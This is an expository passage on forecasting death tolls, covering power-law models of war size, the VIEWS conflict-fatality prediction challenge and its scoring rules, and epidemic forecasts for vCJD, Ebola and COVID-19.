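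Suppose an official had treated the range for Russian deaths as a 90% interval for a two-week war, with the logarithm of the daily death rate following a bell curve. If she had also seen a 20% chance that Kyiv would hold and the war would last two years at the same daily rate, her overall 90% interval would have run from about 3,100 to 365,000 deaths. The 490,000 registered deaths would still have been above that interval, because by September 2026 the war had lasted more than twice as long as her two-year scenario.

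If she had put the chance of a long war at 4% instead of 20%, the high end of her interval would have been only about 13,000, because the interval leaves out the top 5% and the 4% chance fits within that. The interval would have looked almost the same as the one Congress heard, even though she saw a 4% chance of a toll more than ten times as high. To convey that, she would have had to give an exceedance probability, the chance that deaths would pass a threshold such as 100,000.

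## Statistical forecasts of war deaths

Unlike the forecasts for the Gulf, Iraq and Ukraine, which were each based on one war and its armies, statistical forecasts can use the record of past wars and treat the next war as another draw from the same distribution. Researchers use this approach to forecast the final death toll of a new war and the deaths each country will record in the coming months.

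### How large wars have been

In *Variation of the Frequency of Fatal Quarrels with Magnitude* (1948), the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson sorted wars by the logarithm of their deaths. Larger wars were rarer, but the frequency fell so gradually as deaths rose that wars had no typical size. The pattern is close to a power law, in which a tenfold increase in deaths always makes a war rarer by the same factor, whether from 10,000 to 100,000 deaths or from one million to ten million.

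In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, Clauset (2018) re-estimated the pattern using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. His data came from the Correlates of War project, which counts only combatant deaths and includes only wars with at least 1,000 of them. He found that a power law fits the wars with more than about 7,061 battle deaths, roughly half of the 95. Above that size, the probability density of a war with x battle deaths is proportional to x^(−1.53), with a standard error of 0.07 on the exponent.

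Integrating the density from x upwards gives the chance that a war above the threshold kills more than x:

P(X > x) = (x / 7,061)^(−0.53)

To find the toll that a share p of these wars stay below, set this probability equal to 1 − p and solve for x:

x = 7,061 × (1 − p)^(−1/0.53)

For a new war above the threshold, the formula gives about 7,800 battle deaths at p = 0.05, 26,000 at p = 0.5 and 2.0 million at p = 0.95. The high end of the 90% interval, which runs from p = 0.05 to p = 0.95, is about 260 times the low end. Changing the exponent by one standard error in either direction moves the high end to 1.0 or 4.8 million but hardly affects the low end.

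The same formula gives exceedance probabilities:

| Battle deaths | Chance that a war above 7,061 deaths exceeds this number |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25% |
| 1 million | 7.2% |
| 10 million | 2.1% |
| 100 million | 0.6% |
| 8 billion | 0.06% |

The last row is impossible, because 8 billion is roughly the population of the Earth. The power law must stop holding above some death toll, but past wars cannot show what that toll is. The largest war in Clauset's data is the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths.

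Ukraine is a useful test because Clauset's data stop in 2003. The estimates in the previous section put military deaths on both sides at roughly 540,000 to 870,000 by autumn 2026, well inside the statistical range. The ranges that American officials gave Congress for the two armies add up to between 8,000 and 35,000. If both ranges are treated as 90% intervals and scored in logarithms, with lower scores being better, the statistical range scores 2.4 and the officials' range scores between 24 and 29. If the war had ended in two weeks with 20,000 dead, the officials' range would have scored better, at 0.6. The statistical range also depends on the assumption that the war would pass 7,061 battle deaths, which was likely but not certain in February 2022.

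Under a power law, the toll so far is also a poor guide to how much of a war is left. Once a war has passed any size above the threshold, it has a 69% chance of at least doubling, and its median final toll is 3.7 times the current one. The median final toll is therefore 37,000 for a war that has killed 10,000 soldiers and 370,000 for one that has killed 100,000. These figures describe the fitted curve, and a particular war may be visibly close to a ceasefire. Without such evidence, they are a good reason not to assume that the toll of the first few weeks is most of the final total.

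### Heavy tails and the decline of war

A distribution like this has a heavy tail, which means that rare events are so large that they dominate the total. With an exponent of 1.53, the theoretical average is infinite, because wars of size x contribute to it in proportion to x × x^(−1.53), or x^(−0.53), and the sum of these contributions grows without limit as larger wars are included.

A war cannot kill more people than are alive, so the average death toll is finite, but estimates of it depend almost entirely on the assumed maximum. If no war can be deadlier than the Second World War, wars above the threshold kill about 300,000 soldiers on average. If the maximum is 8 billion, the average is about 5.6 million. The median is about 26,000 in both cases.

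The 90% interval also leaves out most of the expected deaths. Only 5% of wars above the threshold pass 2.0 million battle deaths, but they account for about 65% of expected deaths if the maximum possible toll is that of the Second World War, and 98% if it is 8 billion. Even a calibrated 90% interval is therefore incomplete without the probability of exceeding a higher toll, such as the 2.1% chance of passing 10 million.

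Heavy tails are central to the debate over whether war is declining. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that many kinds of violence have declined over the centuries relative to population. He attributed the scarcity of great-power wars since 1945 to causes such as trade and democracy rather than luck.

Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts*, disputed the statistical basis for this claim. They studied conflicts over the last 2,000 years and adjusted their model so that no war could kill more than the world's population. The average toll of large wars in their model was considerably higher than the average in the historical record, because a sample from a heavy-tailed distribution usually contains too few of the largest events. They also found no trend in the time between large wars.

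Pinker had already answered an earlier version of the criticism in *Fooled by Belligerence* (2012). He said that his book described a past decline and did not promise that it would continue. He had also discussed power laws in the book and warned that a very large war remained possible. Much of his evidence concerned homicide and other violence in which no single event dominates the total. His reply works well for homicide, where averages are reliable, but it does not show whether the chance of an enormous war has fallen, which a forecaster needs to know.

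Clauset tested that question by simulating wars from a model in which nothing changes over time. Long quiet periods like the one after 1945 were common in the simulations. He estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

A rough calculation shows why the test takes so long. If about 50 of the 95 wars were above the threshold, such wars began at a rate of 0.28 a year, and each had a 1.6% chance of exceeding the Second World War. The chance of 80 years without a war of that size is then 70%. If the risk had halved in 1945, the chance would be 84%. An 80-year gap is only 1.2 times as likely under the lower risk, so it is only weak evidence that the risk fell. It doesn't show that the risk stayed the same either, and Clauset did not reject the causes that others propose for the long peace.

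In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller separated how often states start conflicts from how deadly the conflicts become. He found that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but he saw no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate. If he is right, a forecaster might expect fewer wars but would have no reason to predict a narrower range of deaths for any one of them.

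Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) reached a more hopeful result in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels*. They modelled all 95 wars instead of only the largest, and found evidence that the distribution of battle deaths had changed, most likely around 1950. Including the smaller wars gave them more data, which makes a change easier to detect. But a change among wars with a few thousand deaths may not extend to wars with several million, so this result is compatible with Clauset's.

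### Forecasting deaths month by month

The war-size distribution gives the same range for every new war above the threshold. The VIEWS project tries to do better by forecasting deaths for particular places and months. The Peace Research Institute Oslo, which runs VIEWS with Uppsala University, counted 13 teams and 23 models in the 2023/24 VIEWS prediction challenge, while Hegre and colleagues list 24 contributions.

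Teams could forecast deaths for every country, for a grid covering Africa and the Middle East, or for both. Each grid cell is half a degree on each side, about 55 kilometres at the equator. For each place and month, a team submitted between 15 and 1,000 possible death tolls drawn from its forecast distribution. For example, if 30 of 1,000 draws exceeded 100, the forecast probability of more than 100 deaths was 3%. Teams had data through April 2024 and forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025, 3 to 14 months after the data ended.

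The organisers wanted distributions because the most likely toll is usually zero. A country with a 1% chance of 120 deaths next month has the same average, 1.2, as a country that will probably have one or two, but an aid agency would prepare for the two very differently.

Hegre and colleagues ranked the forecasts mainly by the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

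Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the toll is at most x, and y is the actual toll. The term 1{x ≥ y} is 0 when x is below the actual toll and 1 otherwise, which is the curve of a perfect forecast. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between the two curves, so lower is better. For a single-number forecast, it equals the size of the error.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 75% chance of no deaths and a 25% chance of 100 deaths. Between 0 and 100, F(x) is 0.75. If nobody dies, the gap is 0.25 across that range, and the CRPS is 0.25² × 100 = 6.25. If 100 people die, the gap is 0.75, and the CRPS is 0.75² × 100 = 56.25.

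The organisers also used the ignorance score and the mean interval score. The ignorance score is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to the correct bin, such as "51–100 deaths". The organisers added one artificial draw to each of the 11 bins to avoid an infinite penalty when a bin has no draws. The mean interval score averages the interval score from the first section over 90% intervals. The table compares the example with a forecast that assigns 100% probability to peace.

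| Forecast | Actual deaths | CRPS | Ignorance score | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Certain of 0 | 100 | 100 | 9.98 | 2,000 |
| Certain of 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.98 | 20,000 |
| 75% for 0, 25% for 100 | 0 | 6.25 | 0.43 | 100 |
| 75% for 0, 25% for 100 | 100 | 56.25 | 2.01 | 100 |
| 75% for 0, 25% for 100 | 1,000 | 956.25 | 9.98 | 18,100 |

The CRPS is better for forecasts that are closer to the actual toll. The ignorance score doesn't measure closeness. In the example, it is 2.01 if 51 people die but 9.98 if 50 die, because none of the forecaster's draws fell in the bin containing 50. All tolls above 1,000 share one bin, so a forecast of 1,100 deaths gets full credit when 50,000 people die. The interval score depends on where the forecaster put the ends of her interval, but not on how she spread her probability inside it.

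The CRPS and the interval score are both measured in deaths, so the largest wars can dominate the results. If 1,000 people die in the example, the forecaster who warned of 100 deaths scores only 4% better than the one who was certain of peace.

### Past deaths as a forecast

VIEWS tested the teams against several simple benchmarks. The most important, which the organisers call "conflictology", treats a country's monthly death tolls from the last 12 months of available data as 12 equally likely forecasts for each month ahead. Meteorologists have long used past weather in the same way. The grid version also uses the records of the eight neighbouring cells, which gives 108 forecasts. Another benchmark draws tolls at random from the past 20 years of every country, so it gives Norway and Syria the same forecast.

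The organisers added conflictology on their scoring committee's advice after the challenge had begun, so they treated it as a comparison and not as a standard that entries formally had to beat. They credited Drauz and Becker with entering a model based on the same idea earlier.

*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (Randahl and Vegelius, 2024) reports country-level scores for the four benchmarks and three of the 16 submitted models over the trial years 2018 to 2023.

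| Forecast | CRPS | Ignorance score | Mean interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeFinder | 44.86 | 0.68 | 806.67 |
| Observed Markov model | 45.90 | 0.58 | 868.26 |
| ConflictForecast | 47.54 | 0.62 | 769.84 |
| Conflictology, last 12 months | 49.36 | 0.65 | 873.53 |
| Worldwide record, last 20 years | 56.17 | 1.14 | 1,101.02 |
| No deaths anywhere | 56.84 | 1.59 | 1,136.80 |
| Last observed month repeated | 158.16 | 1.14 | 3,137.09 |

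ShapeFinder looks for earlier sequences of monthly deaths with a similar shape and averages what happened next. ConflictForecast combines past violence with topics extracted from more than six million newspaper articles. Randahl and Vegelius built the observed Markov model, which puts each country in one of four states: peace, escalation, war or de-escalation. It estimates the chance of moving from one state to the next, simulates many possible paths and draws a death toll for each month with violence.

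Six of the 16 models beat conflictology on the CRPS, and the best did so by 9%. Only the observed Markov model and ConflictForecast beat all four benchmarks on all three scores. The Markov model's margin on the interval score was just 0.6%.

The choice of score mattered greatly for Brandt's negative binomial model with flexible trends. Its ignorance score of 0.72 was close to conflictology's 0.65, but its CRPS was about 9.5 million, so some of its draws must have been extremely large. The ignorance score hardly penalised those draws because it depends only on the probability given to the correct bin.

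In Hegre and colleagues' article, conflictology, a benchmark that relies on the previous year's deaths, did well in 2019 but not in 2022, when the war in Ukraine escalated. Its CRPS, where lower is better, was 9.15 in 2019, compared with 23.02 for the forecast of no deaths. In 2022 it scored 124.00, slightly worse than the forecast of no deaths in any country (120.97) and the forecast based on the worldwide record (120.25). All three scores were poor because none of these benchmarks could anticipate where deaths would surge.

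Repeating the last observed month failed for the opposite reason in 2023, when its CRPS reached 679. A forecast of no deaths always has a CRPS equal to the average number of deaths per country and month, which was about 54 that year, so the error must come mostly from predicting deaths that did not happen. The repeated-month forecast assumed that every month of 2023 would match October 2022, which was probably the peak of the fighting in Ethiopia, just before a ceasefire.

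### What happened in the true future

As of February 2025, PRIO reported that the conflictology benchmark ranked ahead of every team for the first months of the real forecasting window, at both the country and the grid level. The observed Markov model and one of Brandt's models were close behind at the country level, and tree-based models from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich came next at the grid level.

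That ranking rested on about seven months of outcomes. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that the challenge concluded in 2025 and directs readers to an online leaderboard for the results. *Forests of UncertainT(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) describes the Munich models and reports that they finished first among all contributions on the grid, but it does not state whether they also overtook conflictology. These accounts give ranks without scores, so they do not show how large any lead was. None of them gives the coverage of 90% intervals in the deadliest months.

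Conflictology probably did well because the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan were already under way in April 2024, so the previous 12 months were a good guide to the next 12, as in 2019. The more elaborate models may also have looked too strong in the trial years because their designers could already see the outcomes. Either way, the early standings suggest that a complex model may not beat a simple record of recent deaths in real use.

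The official outcomes are also imperfect. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), a paper on another forecasting model, lists 57,166 conflict deaths in Ukraine and 10,243 in Russia from August 2024 to July 2025. The average rates in the previous section imply about 184,000 military deaths a year in the Russia-Ukraine war, nearly three times the two figures combined. The list also includes 10,029 deaths in Mexico, so it probably covers gang violence, which the VIEWS challenge excludes. But if the Uppsala data undercount deaths in Ukraine to a similar degree, a forecast could match the recorded deaths exactly and still be far below the number of people killed.

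### Small differences on a grid of mostly peaceful cells

Mittermaier and colleagues forecast conflict deaths in 13,110 grid cells. In an average month of their training data, fewer than 0.4% of the cells had any. Their first model, a classifier made of decision trees, estimates the chance of any deaths in a cell, and a second model estimates the distribution of deaths if there are some. If the classifier gives a 3% chance, 30 of the forecast's 1,000 draws come from the second model and the other 970 are zeros.

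Their models beat the benchmarks in nearly every trial year, but by small amounts. In 2018 their main model had a CRPS of 0.1300, against 0.1443 for the best benchmark. In 2022 the figures were 1.1274 and 1.1311, a difference of 0.3%. Across the six years, the best of their three versions beat the best benchmark by an average of 0.007.

The differences are small partly because almost every forecast is right about the peaceful cells. The main model's yearly CRPS had a correlation of 0.99998 with the number of deaths, so the score mostly measures how violent the year was.

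To judge whether an advantage of 0.007 matters, Mittermaier and colleagues created artificial conflict data and moved some of the correct forecasts to the wrong cells. Each loss of ten percentage points in accuracy worsened the CRPS by 0.018 with the amount of violence seen in 2018, and by 0.027 with that of 2023, so an advantage of 0.007 corresponds to about three or four points of accuracy. They conclude that the improvement is real and not random variation. The experiment supports their claim that a small difference in CRPS can reflect a useful gain, but it does not measure how much the difference would vary by chance from year to year.

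A comparison by country gives better evidence. Across all countries, the main model ranked fifth out of six on the CRPS, behind even the forecast of no deaths, because it always allows a small chance of violence, which slightly worsens its score in every peaceful country. Among countries that did have conflict deaths in a given year, it had the best average rank on all three scores. An aid agency cares more about the second group, but readers will also stop trusting a model that issues too many warnings about peaceful places.

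The Munich model's advantage over the 12-month benchmark on the ignorance score is partly an artefact. Mittermaier and colleagues give the benchmark a score of 0.86 for 2018, while Hegre and colleagues give it 0.08, probably because they used different numbers of draws. Under the challenge rules, the scorers expand each forecast to 1,000 draws before adding 11 artificial ones. If the 11 are added to only 12 draws, even a correct forecast of no deaths scores 0.82. The Munich model's 0.07 still beats 0.08, but by much less than Mittermaier and colleagues' table suggests.

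The model's worst misses were in areas where violence was new. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the draws were zero, but a significant number of people died. The model was also better at identifying dangerous places than at predicting the month violence would break out.

### Why average coverage can hide failure in the deadliest months

Conformal prediction turns any model's single-number predictions into intervals. A forecaster trains the model on part of the data and measures its errors on a separate calibration set. If 90% of those errors are no larger than 5 deaths, each interval runs from 5 below the new prediction to 5 above it. At least 90% of future outcomes will fall inside such intervals if old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

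Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all cases. Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2025), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, studied monthly deaths by country from 2000 to 2022. In their data, 86.7% of the monthly counts were zero, while the highest 1% accounted for nearly 75% of all deaths. A forecaster could therefore reach 90% coverage with intervals that contained the actual count in every month without deaths but in only a quarter of the others. The many small errors in peaceful countries determine the width of the intervals, making them much too narrow for wars.

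Randahl and colleagues tested several methods for making 90% intervals by randomly splitting the data 1,000 times into training, calibration and test sets. Ordinary conformal prediction performed well overall and badly in months with deaths:

| Method | Coverage in all months | Months without deaths | Months with deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 92% | 98% | 52% |
| Bin-conditional, seven bins | 90% | 90% | 90% |
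| Quantile regression | 99% | 100% | 89% |
| Log-normal distribution | 94% | 99% | 63% |
| Negative binomial distribution | 92% | 99% | 44% |
| Poisson distribution | 90% | 99% | 32% |
| Resampled past errors | 90% | 100% | 29% |

All the methods except quantile regression and the bin-conditional one kept losing coverage as the number of deaths rose. In the first column alone, all seven look adequate.

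Bin-conditional conformal prediction fixes this by calibrating separately for death tolls of different sizes. The researchers sorted the calibration months into bins by actual deaths, such as 0, 1–2, 3–7 and so on up to 149 or more. For each bin, they set an error limit that 90% of its months stayed within. For a new prediction, they kept every possible toll that differed from the prediction by no more than the limit for that toll's bin.

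In an invented example with four bins, suppose the model predicts 5 deaths:

| Possible deaths | 90% of errors in this bin are within | Tolls kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None |
| 1–20 | 15 | 1–20 |
| 21–148 | 90 | 21–95 |
| 149 or more | 400 | 149–405 |

The forecast is then "1 to 95 or 149 to 405 deaths". Ordinary conformal prediction, with an overall error limit of 5, would have given 0 to 10. A user who prefers a single range can report 1 to 405, though this makes the forecast wider. Because each bin has its own error limit, the forecast should include the actual toll about 90% of the time, whether the month turns out peaceful or violent.

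The method widens the intervals, and using more bins widens them further. It also lowered coverage of months without deaths from 98% to 90%, so five times as many of these months had a forecast that excluded zero. This is a reasonable tradeoff for an agency that would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a war.

Quantile regression, which estimates the ends of each interval directly, came close without any bins. Its intervals contained 89% of the tolls in months with deaths, but only 80% in months with 149 or more.

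The random splits make the test easier than real forecasting. They can put March and May of the same war in the training data and April in the test data, but someone forecasting April would not have data from May. Randahl and colleagues acknowledge that conflict data are unlikely to be fully exchangeable. They also tried a single split by date and report similar results, with coverage slightly too low for the deadliest months.

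The highest bin remains a weakness because it starts at 149 deaths and has no upper limit, so it groups a month with 200 deaths with one that has 20,000. In the researchers' simulated data, coverage of the very largest values stayed well below 90% even with six bins. A separate bin for months with more than 10,000 deaths would help only if the calibration data contained enough of them to estimate the errors, and such months are extremely rare.

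## Epidemic death forecasts: variant CJD, Ebola and COVID-19

Epidemiologists can measure several things that forecasters of war have to guess. They can often estimate how quickly an infection is spreading and what share of patients die, and they usually get new counts every week. But their forecasts can still be wrong, because small errors in the estimated rate of spread compound, some diseases take years to cause symptoms, and people who hear a frightening forecast may change their behaviour and prevent the deaths it predicts.

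### Variant CJD and the unknown incubation period

Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) is a fatal brain disease that people can catch by eating beef from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Scientists identified BSE in Britain in 1986, and in March 1996 the government announced a possible link to vCJD. By then about 750,000 infected cattle had entered the British food supply, according to *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2002). Most had looked healthy, because farmers slaughter most cattle at about two years old and BSE takes an average of five years to cause symptoms.

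Nobody knew how many people had caught variant CJD. In 2000, epidemiologists forecast between "a few score" and 136,000 deaths over the next 40 years, as Ingham (2003) reported for the news agency Agence France-Presse. If a few score means 60, the high end is about 2,300 times the low end. It matches the upper limit of roughly 140,000 that Ghani's group at Imperial College London obtained in 2000.

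The group used back-calculation, a method that statisticians had developed for AIDS. In its simplest form, it rests on one equation:

c(u) = ∫₀ᵘ f(u − t) I(t) dt

Here c(u) is the number of people who fall ill at time u, I(t) is the number who catch the infection at time t, and f(u − t) is the probability density of an incubation period of length u − t. A researcher who knows two of these can calculate the third. For cattle, the group knew the number of cases and had a rough estimate of the incubation period from experiments, so it could calculate the number of infections. For people, it had a few dozen deaths. It could tell from the cattle epidemic when people had eaten infected beef, but it didn't know how many people each animal had infected or how long the incubation period was.

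A simplified example shows why the early deaths from variant CJD were consistent with very different final tolls. Suppose that all the victims caught the disease in the middle of 1989 and that none of them died of anything else first. By the end of 1999, 56 people had died. If the time from infection to death follows a bell curve with a mean of 12 years and a standard deviation of three, 31% of the deaths would have happened by then, and the final toll would be about 180. With a mean of 30 years and a standard deviation of seven, only 0.27% would have happened, and the final toll would be about 21,000.

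| Deaths in | Mean of 12 years | Mean of 30 years | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1999 | 19 | 20 | 15 |
| 2000 | 23 | 30 | 28 |
| 2001 | 24 | 44 | 20 |
| 2002 | 23 | 63 | 17 |
| Final toll | 180 | 21,000 | |

In 1999 the two assumptions about the incubation period of variant CJD fit the deaths equally well, although one implied a toll more than 100 times as large as the other. Three years later, the longer incubation period predicted nearly four times as many deaths as occurred.

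Ghani and colleagues used a far more detailed model and found about 15,000 combinations of assumptions consistent with the deaths up to the end of 1999. Combinations with longer, more variable incubation periods also had more infections per animal and produced larger epidemics. The model covered only the 40% of the population with a particular version of the prion protein gene, because every patient tested by then had it.

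The upper limit fell quickly as new deaths were recorded. The last three limits in the table come from *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2003) and apply to future deaths, while the first two apply to the whole epidemic.

| Data up to the end of | Deaths so far | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 23 | More than 1 million |
| 1999 | 56 | About 140,000 |
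| 2000 | 84 | About 50,000 |
| 2001 | 104 | About 7,000 |
| 2002 | 121 | 540 |

Between the second row and the last, 65 more people died and the limit fell by a factor of about 260. Falling annual deaths explain much of this drop. The victims' ages also contributed, staying low and stable with a median age at death of 28. This suggested that young people were more susceptible or had eaten more of the dangerous beef, and therefore that fewer people were at high risk.

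Using data to the end of 2002, the group gave a best estimate of 40 future deaths, with a 95% prediction interval of 9 to 540. A survey of stored appendixes had found signs of infection in one of 8,318 samples, a higher rate than expected from the small number of deaths. When the researchers also fitted the model to that result, the estimate rose to 100 and the interval widened to 10 to 2,600.

Both intervals contained the number of deaths over the next seven years. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* counts 167 definite or probable vCJD deaths in the UK to the end of 2009, so 46 people died after 2002. Three of the 167 had caught the disease through blood transfusions, a route the model left out. The range from 2000 also contained the death toll, which was near its low end.

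The final toll may still rise slightly. A more recent model, in *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, gives a 48% chance of no further cases and about a 5% chance of ten or more. The number of people who carry the infection is less certain. *Estimation of the Exposure of the UK Population to the Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy Agent* reports that a later survey found the abnormal protein in about one in 2,000 appendixes. At that rate, a population of 67 million would include about 33,000 carriers, nearly all of whom have shown no symptoms.

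### Whether so wide a range was useful

A government could not have decided how much to spend on vCJD from a range of 60 to 136,000 deaths, which covers everything from a rare disease to a national disaster. Britain had also taken its main precautions before 2000. It banned the suspect cattle feed in 1988, restricted which tissues could enter human food from 1989, tightened its controls in 1996, and kept cattle over 30 months old out of the food supply. Ghani and colleagues estimated that about one animal in the late stages of infection entered the food supply in Great Britain in 2000, compared with 52 in France and 72 in Ireland.

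The modelling was more useful for deciding what to measure. It showed that better information about either the incubation period or the number of infections would narrow the range, which was a reason to test stored tissue. An early survey found no positives among 3,170 samples. Ghani and colleagues calculated that this result would lower the upper limit from 140,000 to 80,000 if the test could detect infection during the last 75% of the incubation period. If the test worked only during the last 50%, the survey would not narrow the range.

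The high end also gave officials a reason to guard against the spread of vCJD through blood. *New findings allay fears over large-scale epidemic of vCJD*, a press release from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, reports that measures such as a ban on some blood donors cut the worst case for transfusions from 900 future deaths to 300. Researchers at the school thought the worst biologically plausible case was about 50. Three such deaths had occurred by 2009, so even 50 was probably too high, though it was much closer than 300.

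Another group at the school had made a much narrower forecast of about 100 deaths a year and no more than a few thousand over the whole epidemic. Infection Control Today's *New Study \`Optimistically' Estimates vCJD Death Toll* reported that rival epidemiologists thought this too optimistic. But the annual figure was far too high, as the worst year up to 2009 had 28 deaths. The magazine also gave the rivals' estimate as "closer to 136,000", which was only the upper limit of their range.

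### Ebola and a forecast that assumed no further action

An epidemic of Ebola, a virus that spreads through contact with the sick and the dead, was identified in West Africa in March 2014. By the end of August the World Health Organization had reported 3,685 cases in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. In September the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. It projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported ones, if there were no "additional interventions or changes in community behavior". These figures include patients who would survive.

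The gap between 550,000 and 1.4 million reflects only the researchers' uncertainty about reporting. Both figures are based on the same rate of spread, and the second is the first multiplied by 2.5. The researchers got this factor by comparing the number of hospital beds their model predicted for 28 August with experts' estimates of the number in use.

The model sorts patients into three groups by how well they are isolated. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (2015) gives the number of people each patient infects per day as 0.02, 0.03 and 0.3 for the three groups. The model assumes that patients are infectious for six days, so multiplying by six gives the total number each patient infects. The table combines these numbers with the share of Liberian patients in each group at the start of the CDC's scenarios in August, and with the shares that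 Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, estimated for 23 September to 31 October.

| Where patients were | People each one infects | Share in August | Share in September and October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola treatment units | 0.12 | 10% | 20% |
| Home or community care with lower risk, including safe burial | 0.18 | 8% | 35% |
| Home without effective isolation | 1.8 | 82% | 45% |
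| Average number each patient infects | | 1.50 | 0.90 |

An epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person on average, and shrinks when the average is below one. If the average is 1.5 and 10 to 12 days pass between one round of infections and the next, the number of cases doubles every 17 to 21 days. Meltzer and colleagues found that the total was doubling about every 20 days. Moving 37% of patients into safer care was enough to make the epidemic shrink.

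Exponential growth also made the January figure very sensitive to the doubling time. The CDC expected about 8,000 reported cases by 30 September. If cases had then doubled every 20 days, there would have been about 390,000 by 20 January, compared with 1.4 million if they had doubled every 15 days. Meltzer and colleagues put Liberia's doubling time at 15 to 20 days, so uncertainty about the doubling time alone could have produced a wider range than the one they published. They warned that it might be better to limit projections to about three months, but their own ran almost five months past their last data.

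| Cases by 27 December 2014 | Projected without further action | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

The projection for Liberia was 28 times the reported number, but it assumed that the response to the epidemic would not change. Governments and aid organisations opened treatment units, and communities changed how they buried the dead. The condition was therefore not met, so the projection is void, neither right nor wrong, like the 1991 forecast of casualties in a march on Baghdad.

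Forecasts that influence their own outcome can distort a track record. If governments act on the most alarming forecasts and ignore the others, only the milder ones can still be checked against what happened. A forecaster can also defend almost any overestimate by crediting the response. In this case, nobody can say how much the projection contributed. Meltzer and colleagues noted that the United States and international organisations had already announced new commitments, which they expected to make the higher figures "very unlikely".

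The projection may still have encouraged governments to act sooner. Meltzer and colleagues modelled a gradual increase in the share of patients in treatment units, from 10% to 70% over 90 days. New cases would peak at 1,335 a day if the increase began on 23 September, and at 4,178 a day if it began a month later. This estimate of the effect of delay is more useful to a government than the January total, though it is just as hard to check.

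### Testing the Ebola projection another way

The first weeks are the easiest to score because few of the new measures had begun. The model predicted 2,618 cases in Liberia by 9 September, 8.8% above the 2,407 that officials reported. In Sierra Leone it predicted 1,505 by 13 September, 7.1% below the reported 1,620. (The paper's figure is 7.6%, apparently from dividing by the prediction instead of the reported total in this case.) These errors are small partly because the totals are cumulative, and about 70% of the cases in this test had already been reported by the end of August.

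The forecast for the end of September was less accurate. Meltzer and colleagues expected about 6,000 reported cases in Liberia by then. According to the CDC's update, weekly cases there peaked at about 600 in the middle of the month. Even three weeks at that level would have raised the total from 2,407 to only about 4,200. Washington and Meltzer date the main increase in treatment and isolation from 23 September, too late to explain most of the gap. People may have begun avoiding the sick and the dead earlier, which the forecast also assumed would not happen. If they did not, the model was overestimating growth within a month.

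The forecast of 7,600 reported Ebola cases in Sierra Leone was for an epidemic without isolation and safe burials. These measures are very unlikely to have increased infections, so a correct forecast should have been at least as high as the actual number, but Sierra Leone reported 9,409 cases. Better reporting could explain the difference. To allow for unreported cases, the CDC multiplied reported cases by 2.5 in September but by only 2.0 in its update. With these corrections, the forecast becomes 19,000 and the actual number about 18,800. But if the response prevented many cases, the forecast was still too low.

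Researchers can also rerun the model after the event, first with the actual response and then without it. Washington and Meltzer did this for Liberia up to 31 October. The original model had projected about 23,000 cases by that date, but officials reported 6,525. The refitted model gave 6,218 cases with the response, and 9,097 more, or about 15,300 in total, if nobody had been isolated after 23 September. The original projection was therefore about 50% too high even without that isolation. This test is weak because Washington and Meltzer inferred the share of patients in each group from the case counts rather than counting them.

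Short forecasts repeated every week are much easier to score. Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014), in *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, issued a new six-week forecast of the epidemic each week. By the end of October they saw some evidence of slower growth in Liberia. Their forecasts also depended on what people did, but a response has less time to change the outcome in six weeks than in five months.

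### How often experts' COVID-19 ranges contained the outcome

In April 2020, near the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers at Cambridge asked 140 experts and 2,086 laypeople in the UK for forecast ranges with a stated probability (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*). They recruited the experts through social media. The experts included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians, 19 epidemiologists and one virologist, with some people in more than one category.

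Participants answered four questions about the situation at the end of 2020. For each, they gave a best estimate and a range meant to have about a 75% chance of containing the answer.

| | UK deaths | UK infections | Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 75,346 | 6.4 million | 4.55 | 11.8 |
| Experts' median estimate | 30,000 | 4 million | 10 | 9.5 |
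| Laypeople's median estimate | 20,000 | 250,000 | 50 | 40 |
| Experts' ranges containing the outcome | 36% | 40% | 42% | 57% |
| Laypeople's ranges containing the outcome | 10% | 8% | 10% | 20% |

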